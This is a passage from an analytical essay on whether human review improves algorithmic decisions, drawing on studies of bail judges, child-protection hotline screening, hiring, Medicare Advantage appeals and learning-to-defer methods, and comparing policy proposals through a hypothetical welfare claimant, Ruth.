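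However, these judges gave defendants little individual consideration. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. Although the report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, such as whether the defendant was homeless, the judges were more like the caseworker with two hundred screens than one who interviews Ruth. Their record is strong evidence against letting people adjust a prediction after reading a file quickly, but weaker evidence against letting a judge do so after asking questions and listening to the answers.

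### Hiring managers and experiments

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose whom to hire. Managers who made more exceptions, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, hired people who left sooner. An earlier version of the paper reports that the test increased the time new employees stayed by about 15% across 131 locations.

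The comparison took account of the quality of each manager's applicants, so the result can't be explained simply by managers with poor applicants having to make more exceptions. But it shows only that these managers' exceptions were worse on average, and a manager with a bad record could still have been right about particular people. Length of service is also only one measure of a good employee, though Hoffman and colleagues thought managers were unlikely to be sacrificing it for some other quality.

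Laboratory studies avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the experimenter knows the right answer to every question. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can compare tasks scored in different ways. By convention, a gap of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

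People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments illustrates why. Participants made the final decision in two tasks, with help from an AI that was 73% accurate at each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Overruling the AI lost them a net four correct answers per hundred hotel reviews, but gained them a net seventeen per hundred bird pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

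Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the earlier review to cover generative AI, which produces text and images. They found 420 relevant papers, almost none of which were in that review. Humans and AI working together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The exact numbers should therefore be read with some caution, but the results give no sign that adding a human has become more useful on average with newer systems.

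Results vary widely around these averages, and the laboratory task differs from Ruth's case in an important way. Participants in the bird experiment looked at the same picture as the AI and had no way to find out more. Experiments like this test how well people weigh the information they share with a machine, but can't show what they might gain from information of their own.

### Child-protection hotlines

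Staff at child-protection hotlines have information that their screening tools may not use. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each family a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. The score doesn't take account of what the caller has just told them.

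For a time, the tool calculated some of its inputs wrongly, often by treating events in a family's history as if they had never happened, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later recalculated the scores correctly for 11,802 reports.

When the tool marked a family for mandatory investigation, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers still investigated only 66% of these families, and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They overruled wrong recommendations more often than right ones, but followed most of the wrong ones.

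They did better when a score was too low. Among families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

These mistakes were fairly easy for a human to catch because the workers could hear the allegation and look up the correct records, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. In Ruth's case, the equivalent would be software that counted three absences when the caseworker's own diary showed one. Correcting a miscalculated score is valuable, but it doesn't show that the workers could improve on a score that was calculated properly.

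Newer staff might be less likely to notice such faults. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the algorithm's scores more closely than senior workers who had made these decisions before the tool existed. The newer workers may have deferred too much, or the senior ones may have trusted themselves too much, but the comparison alone isn't enough to determine which.

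A randomised trial offers better evidence that people can work well with a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children in a Colorado county whose families had been reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could see a risk score as well as the usual information.

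Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. The teams were also no more likely to investigate families with high scores, so they weren't simply following the score. Their notes suggest that they talked more about who had custody of a child and what had changed in the family recently. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to summarise a long history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

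The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that didn't, so it directly tests the value of the score but not the value of the humans. No group let the algorithm decide alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score would have done better than the algorithm alone, but this depends on their statistical assumptions. The main result of 21% is also less certain than it may seem, because the improvement was only just statistically significant on a broader index of hospital visits that combined six signs of possible maltreatment.

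Even so, the social workers knew what the caller had alleged, which was often the most important fact in the case, and the software had no access to it. The bail judges, by contrast, mostly reread facts already in a report.

### Bias and noise

People can also make decisions worse by being inconsistent. Noise is unwanted variation in decisions on similar cases, whether different people make them or one person does at different times. Bias is error that leans the same way across cases, or against the same group. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in their book *Noise* (2021) that organisations worry a lot about bias and often overlook noise.

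Suppose Ruth applies for help at home, and the office scores her needs out of 100. The software scores everyone six points too low. A human reviewer scores people two points too low on average, but the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of eight points, perhaps because they are affected by the reviewer's mood or the file read just before.

The reviewer has the smaller bias but makes larger errors overall. Each of her errors is the sum of a constant bias, b, and a random part, e, which averages zero. The square of the error is:

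(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e²

Averaged over many cases, the middle term disappears because the random part is as often positive as negative by the same amount overall. This leaves a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This is 36 + 0 = 36 for the software and 4 + 64 = 68 for the reviewer. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes extra weight, which seems right here because Ruth could lose her care if she is twenty points short, while being two points short might make no difference.

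The office could instead average the scores of several reviewers who work independently. Averaging leaves their shared bias unchanged, but their random errors, or noise, partly cancel out. The noise is divided by the square root of the number of reviewers, so the average of four scores has half the noise of a single score.

| Who scores the case | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
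| Software | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 8 | 68 |
| Average of two reviewers | 2 | 5.7 | 36 |
| Average of four reviewers | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Two reviewers are only as accurate as the software. Four are much more accurate, but only if they work independently. If they discuss the case first, or all read the same misleading summary, they will tend to err in the same direction. If their random errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean squared error for four reviewers rises to 44, which is worse than the software's.

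The software's error is also easier to fix. Once the office discovers that every score is six points too low, it can add six points to all of them. It can't correct the reviewer's scores this way, because nobody knows which are too high and which are too low. But until somebody discovers the software's bias, every applicant gets too little. A reviewer who steps in only when she has learned something important would add much less noise than one who rescores every case.

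Real decisions can vary far more than this. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants and another to only 5%. The applicants themselves are very unlikely to have differed that much.

The bail judges varied less, but the evidence that they saw similar defendants is better. Some released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. In the study of hotline screening, senior workers were much more likely to order an investigation, even after the researchers allowed for the risk score and other features of the case.

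However, a judge may be consistent in her own way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes a 2001 study of UK bail decisions by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton, who found that simple decision trees using only a few facts could accurately reproduce the decisions. If each judge follows a different simple rule, a defendant may get neither individual consideration nor equal treatment.

A machine's recommendations can also be consistently too harsh or too lenient. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses preliminary data from the first randomised trial of giving a judge a pretrial risk score, and suggests that the recommendations may have been harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who often overrode them in favour of release would have been correcting a bias. Only one judge took part, so the trial can't show how other judges would have used the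 score.

### Who benefits from the overrides

Overrides can also favour some groups over others. The economist Alex Albright found this in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score when setting bail. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The state introduced the tool as a reform, but it widened the racial gap and didn't increase releases overall.

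De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a second cause. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from them. This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants in her own court alike, so inspecting one judge's decisions would not reveal it.

The Kentucky judges did pay attention to the tool. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compares cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that leniency becomes less risky for judges when they can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong. If judges use this protection for some defendants and not for others, even-handed recommendations can lead to unequal results.

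People don't necessarily correct a discriminatory tool. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. They were about as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Evidence from Allegheny County, by contrast, suggests that overruling the algorithm can reduce racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every family with a high score. The paper originally reported that the workers reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9.

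After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis* and found much the same pattern. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. The workers investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

The workers investigated fewer families of both races, which tends to make any gap smaller and explains part of the reduction. But the gap also shrank in relative terms, since Black children would have been about 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the algorithm and were about 16% more likely under the workers. Before the tool arrived, the gap was 7.8 points. The workers therefore seem to have done more to keep the tool from widening that gap than to reduce it.

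Interviews suggest that workers narrowed the racial gap by looking at the whole report and discounting information that seemed irrelevant to the child's present safety. GroupLens' summary of the same title (2022) quotes one worker as saying that a prison sentence from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, ignoring the irrelevant ones narrows the gap even if workers don't think about race.

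The corrected data also reversed the comparison of accuracy between the algorithm alone and the workers. The algorithm was ahead by 51.0% to 46.5% in the original analysis, but the workers were ahead by 50.4% to 48.4% in the new one. Stapleton and colleagues sensibly decided that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Such comparisons can easily depend on which cases the researchers include.

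Using a tool can also reduce racial gaps in human decisions. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the Allegheny tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. In the Colorado trial, workers who could see the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores, though the sample included only 170 Black children. About a third of the judges in the bail study produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm when they overrode it. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so courts may be able to get better predictions without accepting less equal treatment.

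### What counts as a mistake

An override can look like a mistake because the person was judging something other than what the algorithm predicts. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home or reported again within two years, while the workers want to know whether the child needs an investigation now. Stapleton and colleagues argue that judging the workers by the tool's predictions measures them against a goal they aren't pursuing.

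The outcome can also depend on the decision, as with VioGén's ratings. A child is more likely to be removed from home if someone investigates the family, so a decision not to investigate can look right in the records even if the child was being mistreated.

The same problem would arise in Ruth's office. Suppose the software predicts that she will miss her next appointment and recommends stopping her payment. The caseworker learns about the guard and overrides the recommendation. Ruth does miss the appointment, because the guard still works there. A researcher who compared predictions with attendance would count the override as an error, although the caseworker was right to excuse her.

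Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a conflict of this kind in Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The judges often gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending. This would be a mistake if sentencing aimed only to prevent crime, but courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for their crimes, and the score doesn't measure blame.

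This objection is weaker against the bail study, because the law allowed those judges only one aim. Angelova and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have cared more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its harm to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The measure isn't perfect, since an arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant, but there is little reason to think the judges were pursuing a better goal the researchers missed.

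Disagreement about values can also look like noise. One bail judge may release 95% of defendants and another 70% because they differ about how much risk justifies locking someone up. Neither is wrong about the facts, so averaging their decisions would produce a compromise, not a more accurate answer. Some of the differences between asylum judges probably also reflect disagreement about values, for instance about how much doubt to accept in an applicant's story.

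But values can't explain all the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues found that judges with the same release rate differed widely in how much misconduct the defendants they released committed. These judges had apparently accepted the same trade-off, but some were better at choosing whom to release. Even where judges sincerely disagree about values, a defendant can accept that reasonable people differ about bail and still reasonably object that her liberty depends on which judge was on duty. If the disagreement is about what the law should require, a legislature or a higher court is usually in a better position to settle it than the judge assigned to the case.

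### One model everywhere

Noise has one advantage when a person can apply to more than one place, because someone rejected by one may be accepted by another. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision by a single employer usually does no special wrong. They worry more about many employers using the same arbitrary algorithm, which can shut someone out of a whole field of work.

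Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten will reject her is about one in ten million. If they all use the same software, and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. The average employer is no less accurate, and the total number of wrongful rejections is the same, but the same people are rejected every time.

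A human who can override the software could restore some of the variety. Suppose ten employers use the software, and each has a recruiter who notices and reverses only 5% of wrongful rejections. If the recruiters judge independently, an applicant whom the software has wrongly rejected at all ten has about a 40% chance that at least one of them will reverse the decision.

Real recruiters are not that independent. They may share the same prejudices, or all defer to the software for the same reason, so the second chance may be worth much less than 40%. They will also sometimes override a correct rejection or turn down someone the software rightly recommended. Employers could also get variety without humans by using different models or adding some randomness to their choices, as Creel and Hellman suggest.

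The argument works best for jobs and loans, where one acceptance may be enough. Ruth can apply to ten employers, but she has only one welfare office. Another caseworker might have kept paying her, but that helps her only if she can appeal to someone who will decide the case afresh.

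## What would make human review work, and what could replace it?

Human review helps most when the reviewer has time to look into the case. Few cases reach such a reviewer, so who gets a review matters more than how it is designed.

### Who reaches a human

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older and disabled people. Their members usually need the insurer's approval before expensive treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Only 11.5% of those refusals were appealed, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

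That works out at about 470,000 appeals, 380,000 of them successful, and 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. The appealed refusals aren't a random sample, so we can't assume that insurers were wrong just as often in the rest, which would mean another 2.9 million mistakes. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the patient clearly needs the treatment. KFF adds that a successful appeal may only mean that the first request lacked the right documents, in which case the refusal was reasonable when the insurer made it. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can. The error rate among unchallenged refusals could therefore be much lower than 80.7%, or possibly higher. Even if it was only 10%, about 360,000 of those refusals were wrong, nearly as many as were overturned on appeal.

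Since 2019, the share of refusals that people appealed has risen from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the success rate has stayed above 80% every year. If almost everyone with a good case had already been appealing, the extra appeals should have lowered the success rate. This suggests that many people who could win still don't appeal, though the mix of treatments may also have changed.

The share of appeals that succeed ranges by insurer from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. The figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by people, so they don't show how often AI gets these decisions wrong.

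An insurer or regulator could estimate the error rate among refusals that nobody appealed by rechecking a random sample of them. A sample of 1,000 would usually come within about three percentage points of the true rate, even if there were millions of refusals.

The Brussels Privacy Hub working paper *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) repeats two further objections that Binns made to relying on appeals. Like Huq, he worried that appeals favour people who are already better off. He added that nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received, so the office learns from appeals only about mistakes that harm applicants.

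### What helps a reviewer

Green found little evidence that reviewers do better when they can see how the software reached its result. In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, or when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. People who could see a model's workings became worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

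Asking reviewers to reach a provisional decision before they see the software's answer looks more promising. Green cites two studies in which such prompts improved the decisions people made with an algorithm. Recording the provisional decisions also lets the office check how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score, and whether they were right to. But a caseworker who opens Ruth's file first and finds only three absences in it will probably reach the same conclusion as the software.

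A reviewer needs the power to find out more. Interviews in Australia and hearings in Michigan often brought out facts that the agencies had not known. If many Medicare Advantage appeals succeed because someone sends a missing document, the insurers could have avoided those refusals by asking for the document first. Ruth's caseworker would need time to ring the ward and permission to keep paying until somebody answers.

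The value of independence is less clear. When Nick van Terheyden challenged Cigna over his blood test, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal and an outside doctor reversed it. But Medicare Advantage insurers reverse four in five of the refusals they reconsider, so working for the same company doesn't prevent a reviewer from disagreeing. Neither example compares independent and in-house reviewers on similar cases. Independence probably matters most when a reversal would cost the employer a lot of money or embarrass a manager. It adds little if the independent reviewer sees only the same record of three absences.

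Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for an override but not for agreement, which makes agreeing easier. An office could require reasons for both, but Green listed written justification for overrides among the practices that researchers still had to evaluate, and the case for also requiring reasons for agreement rests mostly on common sense. If each note took two minutes, a caseworker with two hundred cases would spend six hours and forty minutes writing notes, so she would soon start pasting in the same sentence. It might work better to ask her which fact about the person she checked and how.

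An office can also plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this with baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to the scans of ordinary bags. The welfare office could mix invented claimants into the queue, each with a recommendation it knows to be wrong. Unlike an override rate, this measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, but a reliable estimate takes many invented cases. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either way takes around 60 invented cases.

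Planted errors also test only for mistakes someone has thought of. A reviewer might learn to spot wrong dates and still miss a hospital stay that isn't in the file. To test for that, the office could invent a claimant whose good excuse the reviewer can learn only by phoning, and have a colleague take the call.

Publishing reversal rates lets outsiders compare organisations. For example, they can compare Kaiser with Centene because the US government requires Medicare Advantage insurers to report their appeals. But an insurer can lower its reversal rate by making better decisions or by rejecting more appeals. The published rate would be much more informative alongside the results of a random recheck.

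### Sending some cases to a human

Most of these improvements take time, so an office that adopts them may have to review fewer cases. Researchers have worked for decades on how software could choose which cases people review. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the idea of a system that can decline to make a prediction back to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the simplest version, the software decides a case if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. A higher threshold reduces automated errors but gives people more cases.

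A threshold for sending cases to caseworkers does not account for whether they would do better than the software. Suppose the software is right 70% of the time on one type of case, and caseworkers only 60%. On another type, the software is right 90% of the time and caseworkers 99%. A threshold of 80% would send the first type to caseworkers, who would make more mistakes than the software, and leave the second type to the software, even though caseworkers would make fewer.

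Newer methods, known as learning to defer, try to predict the human's performance as well as the machine's. The basic rule is to hand over a case when:

harm of an error × (machine's chance of error − human's chance of error) > cost of the review

If wrongly stopping a payment does $1,000 of harm, reviewing a case of the second type prevents $90 of expected harm, because 1,000 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 90, so the review is worthwhile if it costs less than $90. For the first type, the same calculation gives a negative result, so the software should decide the case even if review is free.

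A human reviewer's chance of error also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when the usual number was about 50. Its method tracks how many cases a person has handled and allows for accuracy to improve at first and then decline with tiredness. In Ruth's office, it would stop sending a caseworker difficult files long before her two hundredth screen.

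A more serious problem with selective review is missing feedback. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting in which the system receives the right answer only for cases that a human reviews. If the system is confident but wrong about a type of case, it may never send those cases for review, and so never receive the answers that would reveal the mistake.

### Five hundred hours

Suppose Ruth's office has 10,000 cases and 500 hours of reviewers' time. It could give everyone three minutes, or choose 500 people and give each of them an hour.

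Suppose too that the software has made 500 mistakes, and that a reviewer catches 10% of the mistakes she sees if she spends three minutes on each case and 90% if she spends an hour. These rates are invented, and the table leaves out any correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn.

| Plan | Mistakes the reviewers see | Mistakes they correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes for each of 10,000 people | 500 | 50 |
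| An hour for 500 people chosen at random | 25 | about 23 |
| An hour for 500 people whose cases include 20% of the mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| An hour for 500 people whose cases include 40% of the mistakes | 200 | 180 |

The longer reviews correct more errors if the selected cases include at least 56 of the 500 mistakes, about 11%. A random selection would include 5%, so the software has to be a little more than twice as good as chance at selecting its own mistakes. If three-minute reviews caught 30% of the mistakes, the selected cases would have to include a third of them, which is much harder.

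Ruth would almost certainly not be among the 500, since a program's confidence reflects only the data it has. Everyone whose excuse is missing from the data would have the same problem, so the office can't treat the other 9,500 people as if they had been left out at random.

The office owes them at least some random checks. It could use 50 of its 500 hours to review 50 people picked at random from all 10,000, spending an hour on each. If the same hidden fault affected one person in a hundred, the office would have about a 40% chance of seeing an example in one batch, and about a 95% chance after six. The fault would already have harmed a lot of people by then, but the office would be able to discover it.

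It also owes them a chance to answer before they lose anything. A message asking why they stayed away is easy to send, but a caseworker has to read the replies, and Ruth can't reply while she is under anaesthetic.

For a welfare office, I would select claimants for human review by the decision they received, not by the software's confidence. If 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions go against the claimant, 500 hours allows half an hour for each. Ruth would get a review without asking for one, and half an hour is long enough to ring her, her family or the local hospital. The office would miss most of the payments it should have stopped, but it could estimate how many there are from a random sample, and a few wrong payments do much less harm than taking away someone's income.

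This plan becomes expensive when there are many refusals. Spending half an hour on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals would take about two million hours a year, enough work for around 1,100 full-time reviewers. That is a lot of reviewers, though these insurers cover 33 million people.

### A better machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision wherever a machine is a suitable decision maker. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, but Huq leaves most of the detail to later work. His use of "well-calibrated" is broader than the statistical one, which requires only that a tool's probabilities match what happens. For example, seven in ten of the people it gives a 70% chance of doing something should go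 on to do it.

The program in Ruth's case has no training data, and it counts correctly. If other welfare offices use similar programs, it may well meet the usual standards, and Ruth would have no complaint. But an auditor who compared it with the office's rules would find that the program can't accept illness as an excuse, although the rules do. A court could then order the office to fix it. This enforceable standard for the software would protect every later claimant who ends up in hospital, including those who never complain. Huq prefers frequent audits to relying on individuals, who may be too erratic a safeguard.

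The drawback is that judges would have to set technical standards, and both sides would need experts. Even if Ruth won her case and got a better program, she might not get her October rent back unless the right came with compensation.

Coglianese reads Huq as arguing for something slightly different. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he says people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. If a program met every industry standard but still did worse than a good caseworker, Ruth could presumably demand the caseworker. Someone facing a biased official or a wait of several years could likewise demand the software. The other proposals do little about bad decisions that humans make without software.

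Coglianese expects people to become more accepting of decisions made by machines. He points out that eBay customers who have used its automated tool for settling disputes are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. But frequent customers are more likely to have disputes, so this doesn't show that the tool made them more inclined to return.

The problem with his proposal is that it relies on average accuracy. Even if the software wrongly stops fewer payments than the caseworkers do, it will be wrong about Ruth, because it treats every hospital stay as an unexplained absence. A right to whichever is more accurate overall would therefore leave her worse off. The office should compare more than two options, since software followed by a telephone call might make fewer errors than either the software or the caseworkers alone. It would also have to measure how often its caseworkers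 are wrong, which many offices have never done, and repeat the comparison whenever the software changed.

### Proof before use

Green would require the office to justify its software before using it on anyone. He thinks better training and design can improve human oversight somewhat, but doubts they can fix it, partly because judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Even perfect oversight would not make an unjust system acceptable, and might make it harder to oppose.

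Under his proposal, an agency first writes a report answering two questions. The first is whether the software should be used in the decision. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they became. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the software is. Reliable software can do most of the deciding when little discretion is needed. Humans should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable. In mixed cases, humans should decide by default, and the agency may add software only if research shows that it helps.

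The second question is whether people can use the software well. The agency would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring the results after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get council approval before using surveillance technology.

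Ruth's office would have trouble answering the first question. Counting absences needs no discretion, but deciding whether someone had a good reason for them often does, and the program can't consider reasons. If the office had admitted this, it would never have given the software the power to stop her payment. Green's proposal is the only one of the five that gives the public a chance to reject a system before it harms anyone. It also holds the agency's leaders accountable for the system, so it is harder for them to blame the caseworker.

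But the experiments would help Ruth only if somebody thought to include a claimant in hospital. Elected councillors may also approve harsh treatment of people on benefits, who are often unpopular. If the software is approved, the proposal itself gives Ruth no way to challenge what the software does to her.

Green's proposal would also delay good systems along with bad ones. He would require agencies to prove that software improves on human decisions, but he wouldn't require the same proof for the human decisions that continue in the meantime. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study would have failed such a test. Green notes that existing rules limit officials' discretion, but those judges were subject to such rules too.

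### A duty to keep checking

Lazcoz and de Hert want to make human intervention part of an organisation's duty to show that it handles data properly, instead of treating it mainly as an individual right. Their proposal needs no new law in Europe, because the GDPR already requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with it, and Article 35 requires an impact assessment before certain risky uses of personal data. An assessment can be required even when a human makes the final decision.

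The organisation would use the assessment to show that its reviewers make decisions fairer or more accurate, and would keep it updated while the system was in use. Lazcoz and de Hert argue that this has to be judged across many cases, because nobody can tell from a single approval whether automation bias influenced the reviewer. If the reviewers don't improve the decisions, the organisation must redesign the process. If no redesign works, its decisions count as solely automated, and Article 22 forbids them unless an exception applies.

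This would work well against the caseworker's two hundred screens. The office's own records would show that she approved nearly everything within seconds, and the office would have to give her more time or stop claiming that she reviewed the cases. Ruth would not have to complain, and nobody would have to prove what the caseworker was thinking when she reached Ruth's file. The other proposals don't put the same continuing pressure on nominal reviews, although Green's monitoring comes close.

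The weakness is that the office assesses its own work. Article 35 requires organisations to consult the people affected only "where appropriate", and a busy regulator may never read the assessment. The duty is also clearest for systems that evaluate people extensively, so an office could argue that a program that only counts absences doesn't need an assessment. And if the office shows that its reviewers catch 90% of mistakes, it may have done its duty even though they missed Ruth's.

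### A right to contest

After the payment stops, Ruth needs someone to deal with her discharge letter. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of the systems as a whole. They model it on due process and place such rights on two scales, from precise rules to open standards and from procedure to substance. A rule might give the office ten days to answer Ruth, while a standard would require an answer within a reasonable time. A purely procedural right would require the office to consider her letter, and a substantive one would also establish that a hospital stay entitles her to the money.

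Of the five proposals, only this one lets Ruth herself make the office respond to the facts of her case. It can also help other people, since one person's challenge can expose a fault that affects many, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out. Once the office learns why Ruth's payment stopped, it can look for others who were in hospital. But it doesn't have to look unless the law requires it, and the right doesn't help people who never manage to make a complaint.

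Someone who does complain may still lack evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who had at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those with no access won 1 of 11.

The gap is striking, but it doesn't show that access helps people win. Stewart says the cases that reach court are almost certainly unrepresentative. In borderline cases, the study counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their complaint was only general, but people with specific claims usually have stronger cases anyway. One researcher also did all the coding.

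Stewart proposes letting people test the system by changing their details and seeing whether the result changes, without making the company reveal how its model works. Ruth could enter two absences and see that her payment continues. She would also find nowhere to enter her hospital stay, which is the evidence she needs. This would give her more than the explanation that the EU Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. One commentary, *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls that ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people trying to contest AI decisions.

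The right to contest is also likely to be the most expensive of the five for each person it helps, because somebody has to deal with every challenge, including the dishonest ones. Its value to Ruth depends heavily on whether the welfare office keeps paying her while she waits. American law lets people withhold a disputed credit card charge while the card company investigates, and the office could similarly keep paying until it has answered. It would then pay some people who turn out to have no case, and it might never recover all of that money. If it stops paying first, Ruth has to live without an income while the office checks a letter that proves she was in hospital.
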